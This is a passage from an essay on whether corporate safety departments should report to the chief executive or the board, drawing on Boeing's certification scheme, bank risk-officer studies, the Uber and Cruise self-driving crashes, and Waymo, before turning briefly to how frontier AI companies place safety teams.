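Boeing is a hard case for embedding safety staff in operations, because some of its employees have done checks on behalf of the FAA while on Boeing's payroll. The FAA lets certain manufacturers do some of its certification work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's employees in the scheme, known as unit members, know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, and they can raise a problem before a design is finished.

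In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (Hopkins, 2025) attributes the crashes to poor engineering design. In September 2019, Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the chief engineer instead of the managers of the businesses they worked in, and that the chief engineer would report to the chief executive. It also created a safety organisation whose head would answer to both the chief engineer and a committee of the board.

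On paper, this was close to what Hopkins recommends for engineers. They stayed with their projects, and their solid reporting line ran to a technical boss with access to the chief executive. The difference was that the unit members needed protection from Boeing itself as well as from its programme managers.

In 2020 Congress passed a law in response to the crashes. The law set up an expert panel to review safety management at companies that do certification work for the FAA on large airliners, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). The panel published its findings in February 2024. NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’* reported that the panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, considered seven surveys and held over 250 interviews and meetings at six of the company's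 locations.

The panel found shortcomings in 27 areas and a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns protected people from retaliation.

Boeing had by then restructured how it managed its unit members. The panel judged the new arrangement better but not sufficient, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking, the order in which the company sends staff home without pay when work is short. The panel concluded that this affected how well unit members could do their work for the FAA.

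This is the appraisal dispute from the battery company, with a federal regulator in place of the head of safety. A unit member might never have her pay cut for an unwelcome finding and still wonder where she would rank in the next furlough. The panel identified an opportunity for retaliation, but that doesn't show how often it happened, and interviews can't show how many findings people softened. Removing the opportunity completely would mean taking decisions on unit members' pay and furloughs away from Boeing. The FAA would then have to judge the work of people it rarely sees, or employ them itself, which would leave them somewhat less close to the design.

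The panel also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and had too little input from pilots in designing and operating its aircraft. A structure can place safety engineers close to designers without giving them enough contact with pilots.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA said in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking the completion of each one.

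By then Boeing had had another failure. In January 2024, part of the fuselage of a third 737 MAX blew out in flight, which Hopkins attributes to a manufacturing defect. A new reporting line for engineers could do little to prevent such defects, because quality on the factory floor depends on inspectors and mechanics. Hopkins argues that quality staff should report to an executive in charge of quality control rather than to local business managers. This would apply the principle of the 2019 change to production as well as design.

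In early 2025, Boeing's chief executive instead set up a working group to write new company values: safety and quality, people focus, trust, ownership and innovation. He told staff that changing the culture "starts with each of us". Hopkins objects that this gives every employee a job that belongs to the chief executive, who controls what the company measures and rewards. His objection is close to Sagan's point about shirking, because when everyone is equally responsible for a task, each person can leave it to someone else.

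Hopkins proposes a reporting system that would address both lost information and shifted responsibility. Employees would report concerns in writing, and each report would go simultaneously to the immediate supervisor, a more senior manager and a corporate safety centre whose head reports to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to reply with what he intends to do, and all the recipients would see his reply. The centre would assess the risk in every report and check that line managers were dealing with the serious ones. Supervisors would therefore keep the responsibility, and the centre would hear of a hazard as soon as they did.

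Hopkins would reward reports for their usefulness rather than their number. Every three months, a panel at each site would choose the most helpful report, and its author would get $1,000 or more. Neither people who reported concerns nor those named in reports would face punishment. Boeing's employees have complained that their reports disappear, so he regards an individual reply to each reporter as vital to restoring trust.

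The safety centre would need a large staff. If one in ten employees at a company of 150,000 filed a report each year, the centre would have 15,000 reports to assess, or about 60 each working day. Hopkins accepts that too many reports would swamp the system. An understaffed centre might rely on supervisors' replies to choose which reports to examine more closely. That would put middle managers, whom some critics blame for blocking change at Boeing, back between the person who saw the hazard and the chief executive.

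## Reporting to the chief executive or to the board: the argument and the evidence from banks

Hopkins wants the head of Boeing's safety centre to report to the chief executive. This works well when the pressure to ship comes from someone the chief executive can overrule, such as the launch manager in the battery company.

Now suppose that the chief executive picked the 1 March launch date herself. She has told investors that the company will be selling packs by spring, and a lender will finance a second factory only if it does. The head of safety can still reach her within hours about the hot gas, but would be telling the person who most needs the launch to happen. If the chief executive decides to ship, the head of safety has no one else to appeal to.

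Chief executives set the targets and bonuses that put everyone else under pressure, and they decide much of what the board hears. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, apply this objection to banks, where a chief risk officer does roughly the job of a head of safety elsewhere. They argue that the chief executive may concentrate on growth in sales, assets and profit, while the risk officer mainly wants to limit the risks taken to achieve it. Before the crisis of 2007–2008, banks made annual profits of around 30% of their shareholders' capital. A risk officer who insisted on caution then would have left the bank earning less than its rivals, and the chief executive would have had to explain that to shareholders before anyone could see the danger.

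The strength of the objection also depends on the chief executive. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) found that the proportion of banks run by chief executives they classed as materialistic rose significantly between 1994 and 2004. A head of safety who has influence with one chief executive may lose it under the next, even if the reporting line stays the same.

### What a chief executive can do that a board cannot

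A chief executive can stop a launch the same afternoon, move engineers onto the problem and pay for more tests. Directors can instruct the chief executive, but they do not run the factory, and they meet rarely. At the larger banks that Aebi and colleagues studied, the boards' risk committees met about four times in 2006. If the battery company's committee met in December and March, it might first hear about the January tests after the packs had shipped.

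Directors also know less about the work and have little time to learn. In a study with colleagues, finance professors Stulz and Tompkins interviewed the chairs of banks' risk committees, who estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of the committees' meeting time. A battery company's directors might need a day's briefing before they could judge whether two failures in forty pointed to bad cells or a bad design.

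Some people think the chief executive should keep responsibility for risk. Governance Intelligence quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote to his company's shareholders that "a CEO must not delegate risk control". He said that if the company got into trouble, the fault would be his and not that of a risk committee or a chief risk officer. A chief executive whose head of safety answers only to the board could come to see safety as a matter for the board and the head of safety, much as factory inspectors may relax when a safety department checks their work.

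The board can also create production pressure. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors, or more directors with experience in finance, tended to do worse in the financial crisis, although the pattern was not statistically significant in every version of their analysis. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Reporting to the board will not help the head of safety much if the directors want to expand as much as the chief executive does.

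A head of safety who bypasses the chief executive may also lose access to her. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the head of safety takes 20 serious disputes to the chief executive over ten years. A manager lower down set the deadline in 15 of them, and the chief executive has a 90% chance of deciding each of these correctly. She set the deadline herself in the other five, and has only a 40% chance of deciding each of those correctly. The table shows the expected number of wrong decisions.

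| | Manager set the deadline (15 disputes) | Chief executive set the deadline (5 disputes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of safety reports only to the chief executive** | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Board also corrects half of the chief executive's mistakes about her own deadlines** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Board does the same, but the chief executive listens less and is right only 70% of the time in the other disputes** | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

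When the safety department reports only to the chief executive, a quarter of the disputes account for two-thirds of the wrong decisions. Letting the department appeal to the board removes a third of the wrong decisions if the chief executive keeps listening to it. But if she sees the appeals as disloyalty and decides fewer than 80% of ordinary disputes correctly, the company is worse off than it would be without them.

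### Reporting to both

The usual compromise is for the head of safety to work with the chief executive day to day but be able to go to the board, or to a board committee, without the chief executive's permission. US bank regulators adopted this arrangement after the financial crisis, when rules under the Dodd-Frank Act required the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal auditors have a similar line to the board, and some researchers want AI companies to appoint auditors with one.

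If the head of safety reports to both the chief executive and the board, her line to the board needs protection, because she sees the chief executive every week and the board only a few times a year. Most importantly, the chief executive should need the board's consent to dismiss her. The same rule should cover changes to her pay and budget, since the chief executive could otherwise use them to push her out. The board should also approve her successor. Otherwise the chief executive could wait for her to leave and choose someone who never goes to the board.

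The head of safety should meet regularly with the board, as with the chief executive, but without managers present. The company could also list events that she must report to the board, such as any decision by the chief executive to override a safety stop. The chief executive would then have less reason to hold such a report against her, because she would be following a rule. If she sent the same written report to both at the same time, the chief executive would not be surprised at the board meeting.

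The head of safety also needs a director she can call between meetings, and the company has to decide whether that call delays the launch until the board has met. If it doesn't, the board could side with her after the packs have already reached the apartment buildings.

Who chairs the board also matters. In 2006, the chief executive also chaired the board at 76% of the 55 large US banks for which Aebi and colleagues had data. A risk officer at one of these banks who wrote to the chair would have been writing to her own boss. The Dodd-Frank rules avoid this by requiring an independent director to chair the risk committee.

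The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) chose a line to the board when it rebuilt its safety oversight. TEPCO ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors. Three years earlier, its own staff had calculated that a tsunami there could rise more than 15 metres, far above the height the plant's defences allowed for. Senior executives put off new defences while outside engineers studied the estimate. A head of safety who could appeal only to those executives could not have taken the matter further.

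In 2013 TEPCO set up a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office that answered to the board, and put John Crofts, a British nuclear safety specialist, in charge. As an outsider, Crofts had no career inside the company to protect, but he also had to learn how it worked. We can learn little from the office's early years about how it would handle a dispute over output, because TEPCO had no reactor running for more than a decade after 2012. An objection from the office could delay a restart but could not shut down a plant that was earning money.

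### Why accident reports cannot settle the choice

Investigators of the Challenger, Columbia and Texas City accidents examined safety organisations in detail, but only at organisations that had failed, so their reports cannot show how many others had the same reporting line and no accident.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether the head of safety should report to the chief executive or to the board, because they leave out the companies that had no accident. Suppose that in an invented industry of 200 companies, the head of safety reports to the chief executive in 160 and to the board in the other 40. If eight of the 160 and two of the 40 have a major accident, the rate is 5% in both groups, and the reporting line makes no difference. But a reader who saw only the ten accident reports would find that eight of the companies used the line to the chief executive, and could wrongly conclude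 that reporting to the board is safer.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators look for weaknesses in the organisation after an accident, and most large organisations have some. Commissions don't investigate companies where the chief executive ignored a warning and no accident followed. The Columbia board's comparison with the Navy's reactor programme has the opposite bias, because the board chose organisations with good records.

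Studying every company in an industry would remove this bias, but major accidents are too rare to give a quick answer. Suppose companies whose safety department reports to the chief executive have a 1% chance of a major accident each year, and companies where it reports to the board have half that chance. If 100 companies used each arrangement for ten years, the first group would have ten accidents on average and the second would have five, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

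Studying banks avoids both difficulties. Many banks, both successful and failed, publish similar accounts, and their share prices show gains and losses every trading day. The 2007–2008 crisis also strained them all at once.

### Banks whose risk officers reported to the board

Aebi and colleagues compared the two reporting lines directly. They collected governance data for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, from US banks' annual reports and other filings. Their sample had 372 banks, but they knew the risk officer's reporting line for only 85, mostly larger ones. Shares in those 85 banks lost an average of 26% from July 2007 to December 2008.

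The analysis controlled for size, capital, loans, earlier share performance and several features of the board. Compared with the other banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 percentage points higher, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower. For a typical bank, that is the difference between losing about 2% and losing more than half. Across five versions of the analysis, returns were 24 to 33 points higher when the risk officer reported to the board and 28 to 37 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive.

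Profits showed the same pattern. Aebi and colleagues divided each bank's total profits for 2007 and 2008 by its shareholders' capital at the end of 2006. The average was about 11%. Banks with a reporting line to the board were 9.5 percentage points higher than the others, and banks with a reporting line to the chief executive were 16.6 points lower.

These very large effects rest on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The rest had some other arrangement or no risk officer. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks in that period had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance director. If one of the seven banks had done 70 points worse, the average for its group would have fallen by ten points.

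The banks also chose their own reporting lines. A cautious bank might both give its risk officer access to the board and buy fewer risky mortgage securities, in which case its caution would explain its returns. Measuring governance before the crisis rules out that the losses caused the reporting line, but it does not rule out this explanation. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no statistical method to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of caution. They did check whether the results merely reflected some banks' habit of doing badly in a crisis, and the pattern remained after they allowed for each bank's losses in the market turmoil of 1998.

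Other formal arrangements mattered less. Having the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no clear difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting it held during the year was associated with an improvement of almost 5 points. By that estimate, banks whose committee met four times had lower returns than they would have had with no committee, and those whose committee met seven times had slightly higher returns. This is probably because banks whose committees seldom met had set them up for show, not because quarterly meetings do harm.

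Aebi and colleagues recommend putting the chief executive and the risk officer on the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board. That goes further than a double reporting line, because the risk officer would no longer be the chief executive's subordinate. Aebi and colleagues expect this change to cost a bank some profit in normal times.

### Strong risk departments and risky derivatives

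Two other studies examined whether risk departments help, without comparing their reporting lines. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large, publicly listed US banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored the strength of each group's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components measured the risk officer's standing: whether the group had a risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five highest-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered the board's risk committee: whether an independent member had experience in finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

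The study measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The average was 4.7%. Banks whose score in 2005 and 2006 was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had about 11% lower tail risk during the crisis. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same gap in scores was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year. A 4.7% fall on a bad day would become about 4.4% or 4.1%. The 13% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a bank's lasting culture cannot explain it. But a bank that becomes more cautious could still strengthen its risk department and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests for this and concluded that it could not explain the whole effect.

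Their data also suggest that banks do not readily change after a bad experience. Banks whose share prices fell most in 1998 had weaker risk departments over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. NASA and BP reorganised after their disasters, but a bank that survives a crisis may return to its old practices.

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates or the chance that a borrower defaults. The data covered the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

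Pernell and her colleagues give two explanations. The first is that risk officers brought their own aim, to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that they came to see the safety margins banks kept as a waste of shareholders' money, and promoted derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the permitted limits. The second is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to do something risky. Managers who knew the bank had a risk officer may have become less careful, as Sagan feared people protected by extra guards would.

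The two studies measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much standing the officer had. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer or an equivalent, so the title alone could not have kept any of them out of trouble. Ellul and Yerramilli also found stronger risk departments at banks with larger derivatives trading operations. They infer that banks facing more risk build stronger departments, while Pernell and her colleagues think the officers encouraged the risk, and both could be true.

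### What happened when the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank rules gave researchers a better chance to test whether risk oversight itself reduces risk, because some banks had to make appointments they had not chosen. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 publicly traded banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to add a risk committee or a risk officer with banks that already had one when the law passed in 2010. If the requirement worked, risk should have fallen more in the first group.

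Share prices became much steadier at all the banks after 2010, but the 14 that had to create a risk committee improved no more than the 38 that already had one.

Contrary to expectation, daily share price swings at banks that had to appoint a risk officer rose relative to those at banks that already had one, by about 23% of the typical level. But only four banks had to appoint one, against 19 that already had one, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more in the crisis at banks that already had risk officers, so it had further to fall afterwards. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the journal version of the study, concludes that there is no evidence of an effect in either direction.

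This is the best test of cause among the bank studies, and it counts against the idea that appointing a risk officer is enough to make a company safer. It is weaker evidence on reporting lines, because the researchers could not tell from the banks' filings whether each risk officer actually reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. They tested only whether a bank had a risk officer. Drexel University's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) gives another possible reason for the result, that the banks with the most to gain had already appointed risk officers voluntarily.

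Stulz and Tompkins support that reading for risk committees. They found that many large and complex banks had set up a committee before the law required one, and that having one did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They don't regard that as a failure, since a bank that measures its risks better may sensibly decide to take more of them. The committee chairs they interviewed dealt mainly with the chief risk officer and did not need to go through the chief executive, so the line to the board seems to have been in real use at those banks.

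How the board uses its information may matter more than the reporting line itself. *Risk governance*, a study of US banking groups, found that groups whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed significantly better. A risk appetite is a board's written statement of how much risk the company may take. At the battery company, the equivalent would be a rule that no pack ships while a venting fault remains unexplained. The head of safety could then tell the board that the chief executive was about to break the board's rule, which is easier than persuading directors to overrule the chief executive on a technical judgement. But these banks also chose their own practices, so the result has the same weakness as Aebi and colleagues' result.

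### How far the bank evidence carries over

A bank makes its money by taking risks, and its risk officer helps it take the right ones. A head of safety at a battery company has no reason to accept more fires for a better return. The incentive that Pernell and her colleagues blame for the growth of derivatives should therefore be weaker outside finance, but it doesn't disappear, because a safety department can also win favour by helping operations trim safety margins to the legal minimum.

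Another difference is that the bank studies mostly measure losses to shareholders, while a fire in an apartment building mainly hurts the people who live there. A reporting line to the board that protects the share price might do less for residents, since directors also answer to shareholders. Bank failures do harm outsiders, and Ellul and Yerramilli point out that insured depositors have little reason to monitor banks. But none of the three main studies measured that harm.

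Banks also have long records of defaults and price movements from which to estimate their risks, though many drew the wrong conclusions from them before 2007. The battery engineer has two failures in forty. A company releasing a new kind of AI system may have no record of the harm it fears most, so its directors would have to weigh a warning without loss figures. A board that meets four times a year is poorly placed to do that, which makes the chief executive's daily involvement more valuable. But the chief executive can also more easily dismiss a warning that nobody can quantify, which makes an appeal to the board more valuable too.

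Banks and software companies are most alike in how quickly their risks can change. Traders can change a bank's risks within hours, and Aebi and colleagues mention this as a reason outside supervisors struggle to keep up. A software company can send an update to every customer in an afternoon, whereas a refinery changes slowly and inspectors can visit it. When a product can change that fast, a head of safety who can bypass the chief executive only at a quarterly meeting would usually reach the board after the release.

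## Two self-driving car companies that rebuilt their safety departments after a crash

Self-driving car companies change their software often and test new versions on public streets. Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, each reorganised its safety work after one of its cars killed or badly injured a pedestrian. No federal rule required either company to have a safety department, so each had designed its own.

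### How Uber organised safety before the crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's test software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

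The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists three failures by Uber as contributing factors, all of which the investigators traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and weak measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

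Uber developed the cars in its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a division with more than 1,000 employees. ATG had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, although he had no experience in safety management. The invented battery company's vice president for products, who is also head of safety, has the same conflict of interest.

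The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* mentions a technical System Safety team at ATG and a separate team at Uber that dealt with its ride-hailing business. ATG therefore had safety specialists to examine the technology, but the person responsible for the safety of road tests also ran them.

In autumn 2017, ATG cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had installed a tablet that made it easier to label events on the road, and it told investigators that using one operator let it increase the number of test vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have noticed Herzberg or discouraged the first from watching television.

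ATG also filmed its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had earned a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017. On the trip that ended in the crash, she spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards her phone.

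Regular checks would have taken roughly one full-time job. ATG had 254 operators in Tempe, so watching ten minutes of video from each of them every week would have taken about 42 hours. As a hypothetical example, if an operator used her phone on one shift in four and any ten-minute clip from such a shift showed it, reviewing one randomly chosen clip a week would have about a 90% chance of catching her within eight weeks.

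Two engineering decisions made the operator's attention more important. ATG switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's own software waited one second before braking hard, which gave false alarms time to clear and the operator time to react. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the software would not brake at full force to reduce the impact. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

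Each decision had a technical or practical reason, but together they were dangerous. ATG had removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and limited its own software's braking, so it relied on one person whom it rarely checked.

The software also could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might cross the road, although ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Engineers had not designed for this hazard, even though ATG trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they encountered them.

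### A warning that reached the head of the unit

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in ATG's testing programme, sent an 890-word warning to the head of the division, other executives and company lawyers. He wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

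Miller worked in operations, and no middle manager had softened his warning. He could object to the testing but had no authority to stop it, and the cars kept driving. Five days would have been too short to retrain the operators but long enough to suspend testing, which ATG did everywhere the day after Herzberg died.

The head of ATG, Eric Meyhofer, also had a reason to keep the cars on the road. Business Insider reported that half a dozen employees and internal documents indicated he wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with figures such as miles driven. A safety department that reported to Khosrowshahi could have bypassed Meyhofer and shown him the damage reports, so that Khosrowshahi saw the risks the company was taking as well as the mileage.

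### What the outside review recommended

Uber commissioned the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, to review ATG's safety culture. The review became public in the autumn of 2018. According to Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*, it urged Uber to learn from aviation, nuclear energy and shipping, but noted that there was "very little precedent" for relying on people to monitor highly reliable systems during real-world tests.

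The review recommended a safety management system like those airlines use. It called for the head of ATG to appoint a senior manager for operational safety and give staff more ways to raise concerns. It also recommended unannounced checks on vehicle operators. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the review called for an outside board to examine ATG's policies.

The recommendations that the NTSB lists do not include a separate safety department or a direct line to Uber's chief executive. A senior manager appointed by the head of ATG could have worked inside operations. But the NTSB credits the review with much of the reorganisation that followed, which did separate safety from operations.

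ATG created a safety department under a new head with a long background in safety management. It moved the operational safety and training teams from operations into this department and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. In a letter to Congress, the company described its new operational safety team as part of an "independent System Safety team" (Uber, 2020). By this account, Uber extended its technical safety work to cover how people ran the tests.

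The new head of operational safety reported to the head of safety, but the NTSB does not say whether the head of safety reported to Meyhofer or to someone above him. Uber said that Khosrowshahi and other senior leaders were reviewing self-driving safety more often, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Warnings could have reached the chief executive through those reviews, but only as long as he kept holding them.

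Uber made ATG a separate company in 2019, with $1 billion from outside investors and Meyhofer as chief executive, Business Insider reported. Uber kept control of most of the board. If the head of safety had a direct line to the new chief executive, it led to the person who had run ATG before the crash. The head of safety could have appealed to someone less invested in the programme only by going to the board or to Uber itself.

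ATG also began letting anyone who worked there report concerns anonymously or ask the company to suspend testing, but someone else still decided whether to suspend it.

Uber set up the outside board about a year after the review recommended it. The board had six members, including specialists in aviation and road safety, and planned to meet every quarter. Uber did not intend to publish the board's findings, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Establishes Oversight Board for Self-driving Development* (2019). The public would therefore have had no easy way to tell whether the company was following the board's advice.

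### What Uber had finished before it sold the unit

When ATG resumed autonomous testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It put two operators in every car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera system that alerted a supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds. Its engineers also changed the software to anticipate jaywalkers and to brake without waiting. In ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

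The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most benefit in the long term, but it did not find that they had already done so. In May 2019 the safety management system was still at an early stage, and ATG expected to need another four or five years to complete it.

ATG was still far from that date when Uber sold it to Aurora, a rival developer, in December 2020. According to Ronn Torossian, who writes about public relations, Uber's self-driving work was costing about $200 million a quarter, and commercial service was getting further away. Around 1,200 employees moved to Aurora.

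Four months before the sale, ATG published an updated safety report with new internal safety management procedures (Insurance Journal, 2020). In April 2024, more than three years after the sale, the NTSB closed its recommendation that ATG complete its safety management system, according to the agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### Cruise and the collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

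Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, analysed the collision in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He found that the car was poor at recognising a nearby accident and at working out what had happened after its own collision. Cruise had also relied on a "minimal risk condition", in which a car in trouble brings itself to a safe stop. Pulling over is usually sensible, but here it made the injuries worse.

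Koopman also criticised how the company responded. Remote staff seem to have known about the dragging before the crisis management team did. Cruise was then reluctant to admit what had happened, and he thinks this harmed the company further. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused it of misrepresenting safety information.

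Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its report to the companies' boards, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgements and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The outside investigations made no recommendations on safety engineering, so they offer little evidence on whether a stronger safety department would have questioned the pull-over manoeuvre before the crash.

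Cruise already had reason to be cautious. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites an August 2023 news report that regulators had told the company to halve its fleet after an earlier crash.

Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and two presidents were running the company when it appointed a chief safety officer in February 2024. Cruise had no chief executive until the middle of that year, so the new officer could not have a direct line to one before then. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

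### Which failures a separate department could have caught

A separate safety department would have helped most with the failures in which operations was checking its own work. The table lists the main failures at the two companies.

| Failure | What a separate department could have done | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Uber cut the number of operators from two to one** | Refused to approve the change until ATG had tested the effect on operators' attention | It might have had no right to approve changes |
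| **Uber rarely reviewed videos of its operators** | Reviewed a random sample itself | Operations might have controlled the recordings or the budget |
| **Uber's software did not expect jaywalkers** | Passed the operators' experience to the engineers | Staff at headquarters might not have talked to the operators |
| **Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath** | Asked for tests of what the car does after a collision | Nobody might have thought of this situation |
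| **Cruise did not give regulators a clear account of the dragging** | Given them the facts directly | Lawyers or executives might have controlled contact with regulators |

ATG's decision to cut the number of operators per car is the strongest argument for separating safety from operations. The cut let ATG put more cars on the road, and the person in charge of operations was also supposed to judge whether it was safe. An independent head of safety with the power to refuse approval could have asked for evidence first.

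Finding the jaywalking problem required someone who knew both the streets and the software. A safety department in Pittsburgh that read only test summaries might have missed it, just as the battery company's engineer would miss the technicians' pauses. Safety staff embedded in Tempe would have had a better chance of finding it.

Cruise's car failed in an unusual sequence of events, and a separate reporting line would not by itself have helped anyone foresee it. Specialists with time to study rare situations might have foreseen it, but Cruise could also have employed such people inside its engineering teams.

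The failure to inform regulators is different because it happened after the accident. To prevent it, an independent safety department would have needed access to the remote staff's information and permission to speak to regulators without going through the lawyers or government relations staff. A direct line to the chief executive would have been enough only if the chief executive wanted to disclose everything. Otherwise the head of safety would have needed to go to the board.

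### Why neither company shows the long-run effect

Uber ran its new safety department for about two years, and Cruise had its chief safety officer for about ten months before the company lost its robotaxi business. Both cases also come from accident reports, which leave out companies where nothing went wrong.

A few more years of testing would not have shown whether the safety department worked, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a company tests ten cars, each driving 200 miles a day on 250 days a year, for a total of 500,000 miles a year. Human drivers in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause one death every 200 years on average, and a fleet five times as dangerous would cause one every 40 years. Two years without a death would therefore be likely whether the safety department was good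 or bad.

ATG changed its speed limit, staffing, software and braking at the same time as its organisation, so if its cars became safer, nobody could credit the new department alone.

When Uber announced the reforms, Koopman suggested a better way to judge them. On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2018), he called for an independent monitor inside the company, regular public reports on whether ATG was keeping its promises, and data on how often operators became distracted. Distraction happens far more often than fatal crashes, so a few months of data could have shown whether the checks were working. He also observed that much of Uber's account of system safety described plans rather than existing practice.

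### How Waymo brings safety to its executives

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a different arrangement at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Staff analyse safety issues in tiers and take the most important ones to a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. The board resolves these issues and approves new safety activities.

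The arrangement gives the safety team a route to senior managers and makes the executives who build the product share responsibility for the decision. It also means safety executives argue their case in a group that includes the people who want to launch. The paper does not specify how the board settles disagreements or whether its safety members can appeal to the chief executive. Waymo may have changed the arrangement since 2020, when its driverless service was much smaller.

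## How frontier AI companies place their safety teams

Like Waymo, companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide where their safety staff belong in the organization. The choice is harder for them because many of those staff help build the product.

### Who checks whom

Operations at an AI company includes researchers who design models, engineers who train them, and product teams who turn them into services such as ChatGPT and sell them. Safety staff work alongside all three groups. Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered model alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), rule-based reward systems (which score a model's answers during training) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The first two shape the product that the tests check.

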